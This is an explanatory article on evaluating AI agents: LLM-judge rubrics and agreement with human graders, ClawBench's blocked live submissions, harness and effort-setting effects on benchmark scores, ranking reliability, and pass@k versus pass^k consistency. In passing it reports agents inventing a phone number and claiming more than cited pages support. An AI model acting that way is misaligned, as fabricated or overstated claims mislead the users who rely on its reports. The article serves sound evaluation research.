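Finally, an LLM judge uses a rubric to score whether the recommendation would help someone choose. The rubric might include whether the agent explained the trade-off between this studio and a more expensive one that is available two weeks sooner. The judge also receives the findings about the arithmetic and the listing page.

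The rubric divides the result into components, and the judge gives each a score s from 1 to 5. With weights w that add up to 1,

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / 5

A result passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3 out of 5. With three equally weighted components, scores of 5, 5 and 3 pass at 87%, but 4, 4 and 4 fail at 80%. A submission in the wrong format gets zero. A false or unverified claim doesn't automatically fail a result, because it may matter little to the whole.

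Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in Claude Code, each passed 42 of 77 tasks (54.55%), the highest pass rate. Across all 23 combinations of agent, model and effort setting, 32.30% of runs passed. Different systems led on different types of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Highest pass rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 16 | 56.25% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Comparison | 25 | 48.00% | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
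| Planning | 12 | 66.67% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Analysis | 11 | 54.55% | GPT-6 Sol (maximum effort), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Customised files and tools | 13 | 76.92% | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that an overall ranking hides distinct strengths. That is plausible, but the leaders in every row are only one task ahead of the next system, and each system attempted each task once. The wider gaps between one system's results on different kinds of task are more convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, led on lookup but passed only two of the 11 analysis tasks.

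The 54.55% figure also depends heavily on the score required to pass. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.71% of the tasks at a cutoff of 75% and 11.69% at a cutoff of 95%. The ranking of the systems changes much less for cutoffs between 75% and 90%, so the results are better evidence of which systems do well than of how often a user would be satisfied. But the ranking can also depend on how evaluators summarise the scores. GPT-6 Sol in the harness Qwen Code ranked seventeenth of 19 by average score but eighth by pass rate.

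The lost points often concern things users would care about. One user asked for a quick market check before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to holidaymakers. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals. In other cases an agent found an important fact but left it out of the final files, much like the omissions in ShellBench. The most common research fault among four high-scoring systems was claiming more than the source supported. For instance, Opus 5.5 suggested that a bookshop reward referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the thank-you.

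### How closely the judge agrees with people

To validate the grading, Huang and colleagues had two people repeat parts of it independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, written κ, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If they agree on a share pₒ of cases, and would agree on a share pₑ by chance given how often each uses each verdict, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

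Two graders who each pass half of all results at random will agree half the time. If two graders with those pass rates agree 80% of the time, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The team used a weighted version that penalises a small disagreement, such as scores of 4 and 5, less than a large one.

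On 90 claims and their cited pages, agreement (κ) averaged 0.709 between the model judge and a person, compared with 0.810 between the two people. On 72 scored rubric components, the figures were 0.628 and 0.642, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the two people agreed only moderately on the rubric, so a judge that imitated one of them perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

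The team also planted 472 errors in agents' results, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. The full grading method caught 90.7% of them, compared with 80.7% for a judge with one general prompt. It also rejected 14 of 120 claims (11.7%) that nobody had altered. It was stricter overall, giving the same 50 results an average score of 50%, compared with 67% from a judge that had the rubric but no findings from the program or the cited pages. One likely reason is that a judge without those findings gives credit for claims that merely sound right.

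Checking live pages also causes false failures, because a recommendation can be right when the agent makes it and wrong a month later. When the team regraded finished results after 30 days, scores had fallen by 7.6 points, and most of that drop had happened by day 20. The later changes would not have mattered to a user who booked on the first day. Grading promptly solves most of this problem. When three agents repeated the tasks 30 days apart and were graded immediately each time, their scores showed no general decline and their ranking stayed the same.

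### What an agent actually submits

It is easier to safely grade an agent that recommends a studio than one that applies for it, because a live application could commit someone to a lease. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. A person first completes each task while software records the final request that the browser would send to the site. When an agent's browser sends a matching request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.

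TIGER-Lab's public page for *ClawBench* describes two stages of grading. A program checks whether the blocked request has the right destination and form, then an LLM judge compares its contents with the user's instruction. An agent that orders food to the wrong address would pass the first check but fail the second. One system reached the right request in 63 of 130 tasks (48.46%), but the judge accepted its submission in only 24 (18.46%).

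TIGER-Lab ranks systems by the first figure and breaks ties with the second. NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard* does the reverse. An agent that often submits the wrong thing could therefore rank high on one list and low on the other.

The program's check is not enough on its own. While trying to buy from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the right kinds of product in the basket and began to fill in the address, then stopped mid-word. The shop's page had already sent a preliminary request with empty address fields. That request matched the expected form, so a program alone would have recorded a completed order.

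The paper's scores follow a looser rule than the one on the public page. The paper's judge can pass a run that never sent the final request, if the agent completed all the required steps and stopped at a permitted point. The block was triggered in 111 of the 1,224 runs, but the published success rates add up to 215 passes, so at least 104 passes came from runs without a captured submission. Under the two-stage rule, the average success rate would have been at most 9.1%, compared with the 17.6% that the paper's scores imply. Some users would accept a completed form that they only have to send, but others would wrongly assume that their flight was booked.

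### Errors that LLM judges add

Zhang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. These figures are less reassuring than they look because most runs failed, and any two graders who fail nearly every run will usually agree. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have matched the reviewers 91.5% of the time.

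In the published totals for GPT-5.4, the judge passed ten runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same runs. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance, with a κ of about −0.08, compared with about 0.85 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 would score low with either grader, so the choice of grader has little effect on its rank, but the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to which of its tasks succeeded.

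The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also came first. The totals show no sign that it favoured itself, since the reviewers passed slightly more of Sonnet's runs than the judge did.

The judge also made other errors on individual runs. It passed a run on the website of the charity Make-A-Wish even though it wrote in its explanation that the agent had invented a phone number. In another run, the agent was told to order one 20-piece box of chicken nuggets and added exactly that, but the judge objected because the human reference had two boxes of ten. The order failed anyway, because the agent never submitted it properly. A reference run helps the judge, but it can also lead the judge to require one person's way of doing a task.

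Judges can also miss serious errors when they don't have the right evidence. In an experiment with simulated tools, Gurram ran the same tasks with and without one wrong detail in the first tool call, such as Manchester in place of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the wrong detail increased wrong answers by 22.0 points according to a program with access to the correct tool results, but by only 2.5 points according to a panel of three LLM judges. The judges had only a description of each task to compare with the answer, and a weather report for Manchester looks much like one for London, though a user in London would notice the difference.

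In the same study, agreement (κ) between LLM judges and the majority vote of three people ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. The models were older, and agreement with these people is an imperfect standard because they had worked from the same poor references. Still, the range is a reason to distrust the general claim that LLM judges match human graders. Evaluators need to show that it holds for the judge, prompt and tasks they use.

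### Whose taste a rubric contains

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can only enforce the preferences written into it. EverydayBench specifies which unstated needs matter, how much weight each component gets and what deserves a 5. In some tasks, a top score requires the agent to name the runner-up and say how much more or less it costs. A shopper who wants a one-line verdict might find that answer worse.

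The two human annotators who checked EverydayBench used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but not that the people who make such requests would choose those criteria. Huang and colleagues partly concede this by defining success through observable properties of the work and explicitly excluding a user's subjective satisfaction. They varied the cutoff for passing but report no test with different weights or a different group of authors, so we don't know how much another team's taste would change the ranking.

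Grading by people's overall verdicts instead of a rubric would still involve taste. The maintainers in the coding study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. With a rubric, the preferences are at least written down, so a reader who doesn't care about the runner-up can see why an agent lost points. A rubric can also be used to separate matters of taste from plain defects. Almost any tenant would share most of the requirements in the studio example, such as correct arithmetic and a rent that matches the listing.

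Companies can go further because they know whose taste matters to them. According to Anthropic, Descript, which makes video-editing software, began by grading its agent's work by hand and now uses LLM judges with criteria that its product team wrote. People regularly check the judges' verdicts. In short, the judges assess whether the agent avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well. A public benchmark has no single group of users who can define what doing it well means.

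## How prompts, tools and settings around a model change its score

A grader assesses only what an agent submits, which depends on the harness as well as the model. If two products run the same model with the same settings, any lasting difference between them comes from their harnesses. Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects benchmark scores. If the effect is large, a leaderboard of models is a poor guide to the products people use.

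### What a harness controls

The harness starts every run with a system prompt and descriptions of the tools. Liu and Han measured this opening text at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the coding agent OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Anthropic found that a single line in Claude Code's system prompt, which set a word limit, lowered one evaluation's score by 3%.

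In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a harness with features they could switch off one at a time, and tested it on 107 medical tasks. One feature showed the model its current plan at every step. On tasks that required the agent to work through a hospital's web applications, GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate fell from 18% to about zero without the plan, and the median length of its runs fell from 176.5 steps to 63. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did equally well on these tasks with and without the plan.

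The harness also determines which tools the model has and how it must call them. In another version of the medical harness, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command. Qwen3.6 instead called the tools it found directly by name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. The agent Hermes also has a tool search, and when the researchers switched it off, Qwen3.6's pass rate on 12 web tasks rose from 17% to 50%.

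A long run's history can exceed the number of tokens the model can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode then summarise the older steps, while mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history and stops when it reaches the limit. In a test that lowered the limit to 65,536 tokens to make summaries necessary, switching them off in the medical harness cut Qwen3.6's pass rate on the web tasks from 44% to about 5%. At the models' normal limits, the product harnesses in the study summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so this effect matters mainly in long runs.

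When a request fails or an answer breaks off, the harness may repair the problem before it affects the result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report this effect in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness repeated failed requests, removed duplicates, deleted summary rows and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted exactly the same data in every run. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still got full marks, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero. The original harness hid these differences, which someone using the same models in a more basic harness would soon notice.

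Finally, the harness determines when an agent stops. In the medical study, the harness ZeroClaw reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation attempts with Qwen3.6, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer. On calculations and searches of patient records, the choice of harness usually affected whether an agent answered more than how good its answers were. For a given model and type of task, answer rates differed by up to 54 points between harnesses, but scores on the questions that every harness answered mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points. A missing answer lowers the score as much as a wrong one, but a user would notice the difference between an agent that gets stuck and one that makes a mistake.

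### Why a user may get a different system

Popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. During their own study, Claude Code went from version 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. Many updates probably leave scores unchanged. In the research they cite, 35 successive releases of one harness did not significantly raise its score with a fixed model, but nearly doubled the tokens it used. Customers of such a product could reach their usage limits sooner while its benchmark score stayed the same.

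Evaluators also alter products to make a test fair. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the coding benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) switched off the web tools in Claude Code and Codex. They also blocked all network access except the connection to the model, so that agents could not download the published fixes, and limited each task to 50 minutes. A developer who uses Claude Code at work can normally search the web and has no such deadline. Blocking network access can also disable part of a product. OpenCode downloads a component of its search tools on first use, so Liu and Han had to install it in advance.

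Other leaderboards don't test the product at all, but run each model in a standard harness that few customers use.

### Reports of large effects

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to Zhang and colleagues, who want evaluators to disclose the harness behind every score. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9 points that separated six leading models in SEAL. If one developer reports a score from its own harness and another reports one from SEAL, readers could easily rank the models incorrectly.

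Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a leaderboard published by the company Morph and report no reruns. OpenAI later found that many SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three harnesses of their own design. They ran each of the nine combinations twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most five points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

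The design of this experiment favoured large harness effects because the researchers chose models with similar scores, and their simplest harness had no retries, no compression of the history and no checks on the model's work. They report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200. They don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 applies elsewhere.

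The ComtradeBench study also ran τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with its four included prompting strategies. One uses the model's built-in format for tool calls, and another adds worked examples. Under "act", the model writes each action as text, and under "react", it writes out its reasoning before each action. Changing only the strategy moved a model's score by up to 0.267 out of 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under "act" but came last of three models under "react".

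However, each model attempted only 15 tasks with each strategy, once per task, so a shift of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two sets of 15 would differ by four or more about 20% of the time. The shift is also the largest of 18 such differences (three models, each with six pairs of strategies). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the noise was about as large as the effect and that the differences were not statistically significant. The result is a good reason to test prompting strategies on more tasks, but it is weak evidence that the strategies change the ranking.

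### Harness swaps compared with reruns

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, published in October 2026, Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness alters results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode: two from Qwen, two from DeepSeek, GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview and Claude Opus 5.5. They tested all seven on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had expected to take an engineer more than an hour, and four of them on another 447 tasks as well. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five models in all three.

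No harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each harness scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the remaining one. Averaged over all seven models, the differences between harnesses were 0.4 to 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The larger set of tasks allowed the researchers to estimate how large the differences between harnesses could be. Four models and three pairs of harnesses gave 12 differences, and for eight of them the 90% confidence interval lay entirely within five points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval excluded a difference of more than two points in either direction. Their scores were this close even though their opening texts differ greatly in length.

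Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. In the median case, rerunning the hard tasks changed 13% of the outcomes, switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. The model edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun. The 26% partly reflects some models being stronger than others, but it also means that two models with similar scores can pass different tasks.

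The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set show why the reruns were needed. In the first run, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who had made only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs together the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

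There were clear exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076).

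On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest with the OpenCode harness, 14 points above its score with mini-SWE-agent over two runs. On the larger set, it scored about the same with both.

The harnesses often differed more in cost than in pass rate. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, but with so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

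A harness with a short system prompt can still be expensive to run if it takes many steps, because every step sends the accumulated history again. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest opening text but used the most tokens. It took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Users who pay for tokens would notice such differences even if the benchmark scores were identical.

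The study is the most careful of the direct comparisons, but it mainly covers coding. The researchers also tested one model on a spreadsheet benchmark and a data-analysis benchmark, and found no consistent advantage for any harness on either. For a single model, they could have missed a difference of less than about five points.

### Shares of the variation

Dan and colleagues got similar results with three open-weight models: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling. Each model attempted all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another coding harness. GLM-5.3's scores in the three harnesses differed by at most 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by at most 1.7. Inkling scored 91.6% in OpenCode, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% in Pi. Token use again varied with the combination of model and harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent,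 while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three.

They then split the variation in the individual results by its source:

- the task: 31.7%
- the model: 2.65%
- the harness: 0.29%
- particular pairings of model and harness: 0.36%
- everything else, including chance differences between attempts: 65.0%

These percentages make the model and the harness look unimportant because a single attempt either passes or fails, and the outcome depends mostly on the task and on chance. The model's share is under 3%, yet Inkling's average score was more than eight points below Kimi K3's, a difference that users could well notice. It is more useful to compare the shares with each other. The model's share is about nine times the harness's, and about four times the combined share of the harness and the pairings.

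Wang and colleagues found a larger role for the harness in their medical study. They ran five models in five released harnesses, three times each, and averaged each run's results over the tasks, which removes most of the variation due to tasks and chance. The model accounted for 58% of the remaining variation, the harness for 12%, particular pairings of model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Because of the averaging, these shares can't be compared directly with those from SWE-Bench Pro V2. On searches of long patient records, the harness and the pairings together accounted for 40%. Even there, with all five models included, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness.

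### How reliably a benchmark ranks models

These studies measure the size of harness effects. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, instead ask whether models would rank in the same order on other tasks and harnesses of the same kind. They use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, to split the variation in scores into components and work out how each one affects a conclusion.

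Four components matter for ranking models:

- Vₘ is the variation between models' average results over all tasks and harnesses. It is what the ranking is supposed to measure.
- Vₘₜ is the variation that arises because some models do relatively well on some tasks and badly on others.
- Vₘₕ is the variation that arises because some models do relatively well in some harnesses and badly in others.
- Vₑ is everything left over, including chance in single attempts.

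If every model attempts t tasks in each of h harnesses, the reliability of the ranking is

R = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₜ/t + Vₘₕ/h + Vₑ/(t × h))

R runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured results and the averages they would have over all such tasks and harnesses. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't affect R, because it leaves the models' order unchanged.

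More tasks shrink Vₘₜ/t and Vₑ/(t × h), but they do nothing to Vₘₕ/h. Even with unlimited tasks, R can't exceed

Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₕ/h)

Suppose that Vₘ is 0.6, Vₘₜ is 1, Vₘₕ is 0.3 and Vₑ is 3.3. These values are invented. The table shows the reliability of several designs.

| Harnesses | Tasks | Attempts per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.75 |
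| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.88 |

With two harnesses, increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 500 raises the reliability only from 0.75 to 0.79. Using six harnesses on the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.88, with less than a third as many attempts as two harnesses on 500 tasks.

A buyer usually wants to rank complete systems. Differences between harnesses, and the advantages of particular pairings, then count as part of what the benchmark should measure. If Vₕ is the variation between harnesses' averages and Vₕₜ the variation in how harnesses do on different tasks, the reliability of a ranking of systems is

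(Vₘ + Vₕ + Vₘₕ) / (Vₘ + Vₕ + Vₘₕ + (Vₘₜ + Vₕₜ + Vₑ)/t)

If Vₕ is 0.2 and Vₕₜ is 1, then 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.91. So the same results could rank the systems much more reliably than their models.

Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of fixed systems were more reliable than rankings of models in results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover nine benchmarks, 54 models, 13 harnesses and 29,923 attempts. Depending on the benchmark, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models.

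Adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks could reach a reliability above 0.75 by adding tasks alone.

The researchers also estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses match when both use the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

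The low estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are about equally good, Vₘ is small and the ranking will be unreliable however well designed the benchmark is. A reliable ranking also doesn't guarantee reliable percentage scores, which were much less reliable than the ranking on every benchmark.

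### How the findings fit together

Liu and Han found no average difference between harnesses, while Hardy and colleagues found that which model scores best can depend heavily on the harness. Both findings can be true because opposite effects in particular pairings of model and harness can cancel out in an average. Liu and Han's results include an example, from two models that each attempted the 45 hardest tasks twice in every harness.

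| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 47 of 90 | 47 of 90 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 41 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| OpenCode | 54 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| All three | 142 of 270 | 142 of 270 |

HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tie in Claude Code and in the overall total, but HY4-Preview leads by ten points in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads by ten in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance. If they aren't, a leaderboard that used Claude Code would rate the models as equals, even though mini-SWE-agent users would have reason to prefer HY4-Preview and OpenCode users would have reason to prefer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

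The studies also compared different kinds of harness. Liu and Han used three mature products, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard usually compares a general-purpose harness with one made for the benchmark, which can produce large differences. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, which is designed for code repair, and 34% in the general harness. Scores also depend on how well an evaluator connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Most users of finished coding products won't face differences this large, but a company that builds its own agent might.

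How much the harness matters also depends on how similar the models are. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used three similar models in their controlled experiment, so the variance between models was small and the harness had the larger effect. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, the variance between harnesses on searches of patient records was 0.64 times the variance between models when all five models were included, but 1.45 times when only the three main models were. The ShellBench results fit this explanation, since the harness mattered as much as the model only among the five best models.

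A limit of five points is small for someone deciding whether an agent can fix code at all. But it is about as large as the whole range of scores among the six leading models that SEAL tested on SWE-bench Pro, so a harness effect of that size could change their order. People choosing between leading products are usually comparing systems about this close.

### Reasoning effort

Scores also depend on the model's effort setting. People who use a model through a product often get the company's default setting, as most Claude Code users did in March 2026.

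Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol in Codex on EverydayBench at five effort settings. It passed 23 of the 77 tasks (29.87%) at the lowest setting and 35 (45.45%) at the highest. On the 11 analysis tasks, the number passed rose from two to six. The highest setting took almost nine minutes per task instead of two and cost about five times as much.

Raising the effort setting didn't always raise the score. GPT-6 Sol passed one task fewer at medium effort than at low, and two fewer at the second-highest setting than at the one below it. It attempted each task only once at each setting, so such small reversals could easily be chance. The 12-task difference between the lowest and highest settings is harder to explain by chance.

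The effect of a different effort setting can be mistaken for the effect of a harness. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol did better in Codex at high effort (38.96%) than in Qwen Code at medium effort (32.47%). At medium effort in Codex, it passed 28.57%, three tasks fewer than in Qwen Code. Their comparison of harnesses with GPT-5.6 Luna has the same problem, since only Codex ran at high effort. The other three harnesses can be compared with each other because they ran at medium effort. Luna passed 17 tasks in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code.

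The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning on the hard coding tasks, its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The increases, of 2.2 and 3.4 points, amount to only one or two of the 45 tasks. Still, evaluators can't assume that a setting that helps in one harness will help in another.

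### What evaluators can do

The easiest remedy is to disclose the conditions behind each score. Zhang and colleagues propose that every score come with a "harness card" listing the time and step limits, the tools, how the history is handled, the rules for retrying and stopping, the output checks, and the permissions. Readers could then see when two scores came from different conditions, though the card would not separate the model's contribution from the harness's. For a commercial product, the card would also need to include the exact version and effort setting, because both can change without a new model.

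To support a claim about models, evaluators need to test them in more than one harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest at least two models in two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Even with two harnesses, reliability can't rise very high if scores depend heavily on which model is paired with which harness, as the invented example showed. Adding harnesses raises the cost, but evaluators can save money elsewhere. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They also calculate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. This advice suits someone who wants a general ranking, but scores on eight other kinds of work are less useful to a company that needs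 an agent for only one.

Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun with every reported difference between harnesses. Evaluators also need enough tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a five-point difference about 80% of the time.

Buyers can avoid much of the argument about models and harnesses by testing the product as shipped, with its default settings and its usual access to the web. Their results would apply only to that version, so they would have to repeat the test after important updates. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed only four of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' benchmark, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a better system. The researchers suggest using such nearly solved benchmarks to check new releases of agents, because a failure on a task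 that every recent system has passed gives developers good reason to look for a fault.

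## Average success and consistent success

An average pass rate can mislead even a company that tests exactly the product it will use. Suppose two agents average 70% on the same tasks. One always solves the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Over three attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only 34.3% (0.7³).

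Someone who uses the steady agent soon learns which jobs to give it. The erratic agent might get a weekly expense report right for two weeks and wrong in the third, so its user has to check every report.

### Counting repeated attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

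pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks.

| Agent | Average pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a number of attempts. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are

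pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that passes four attempts out of five has an estimated pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. Cubing its 80% pass rate would give 51.2%, and estimates made that way are too high on average.

Pass@k suits a user who can try several times and recognise a good result, such as a programmer with a thorough test suite. Pass^k suits a user who needs the same job to work every time, such as a shop whose agent handles the same refund request from many customers. The ordinary pass rate best suits someone who asks once and accepts the answer.

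ClawBench (not the benchmark of the same name that uses live websites) reports pass^k on the grounds that "Users experience the worst run, not the average." That is an exaggeration for people who make each request once, but it fits people who delegate the same job every week.

### What ShellBench counted

In an article about ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday personal tasks, Rubio-Licht wrote that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy dropped from 75% in one test to 49% when the test was repeated twice more. Both percentages summarise the same attempts, though this description makes it sound as if the agent did worse on later tries.

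In the study by Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of 1,500 combinations of task, harness and effort setting. At least one attempt passed for 75.1% of the combinations, and all three passed for 48.8%. The average pass rate for single attempts, which is comparable to an ordinary benchmark score, was 62.5%.

These percentages imply that about 15% of the groups had two passes, 12% had one and 25% had none. All three attempts therefore had the same outcome in roughly three-quarters of the groups. If GPT-6 Astra had had a 62.5% chance of passing each attempt, regardless of the task, it would have passed all three in only 24% of the groups and at least one in 95%.

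Ranking models by pass^3 instead of the average changes the order of some of them.

| Model | Average pass rate | All three attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol has a higher average than GPT-6.2 Astra but passes all three attempts slightly less often, and the same is true of Hy4 compared with Claude Opus 5.5. With only 100 tasks, these reversals could be due to chance. The top and bottom of the table differ more, with GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^3 at 79% of its average pass rate and Hy4's at 57%.

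Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading. Koc points out that the judge graded each attempt only once. If the judge passes correct work 95% of the time, an agent that does a task correctly three times would get three passes only 86% of the time. Grading the same outputs repeatedly would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

### Reliability and capability

Passing repeatedly is only part of what people mean when they call an agent reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve measures in four groups:

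- consistency, which covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps in a similar order, and cost about the same
- robustness, or how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction
- predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are

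They ran 15 models five times each on 165 GAIA questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks that contained errors. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules than older ones. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

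To measure whether outcomes are consistent, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of an agent's runs that pass a given task, and average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

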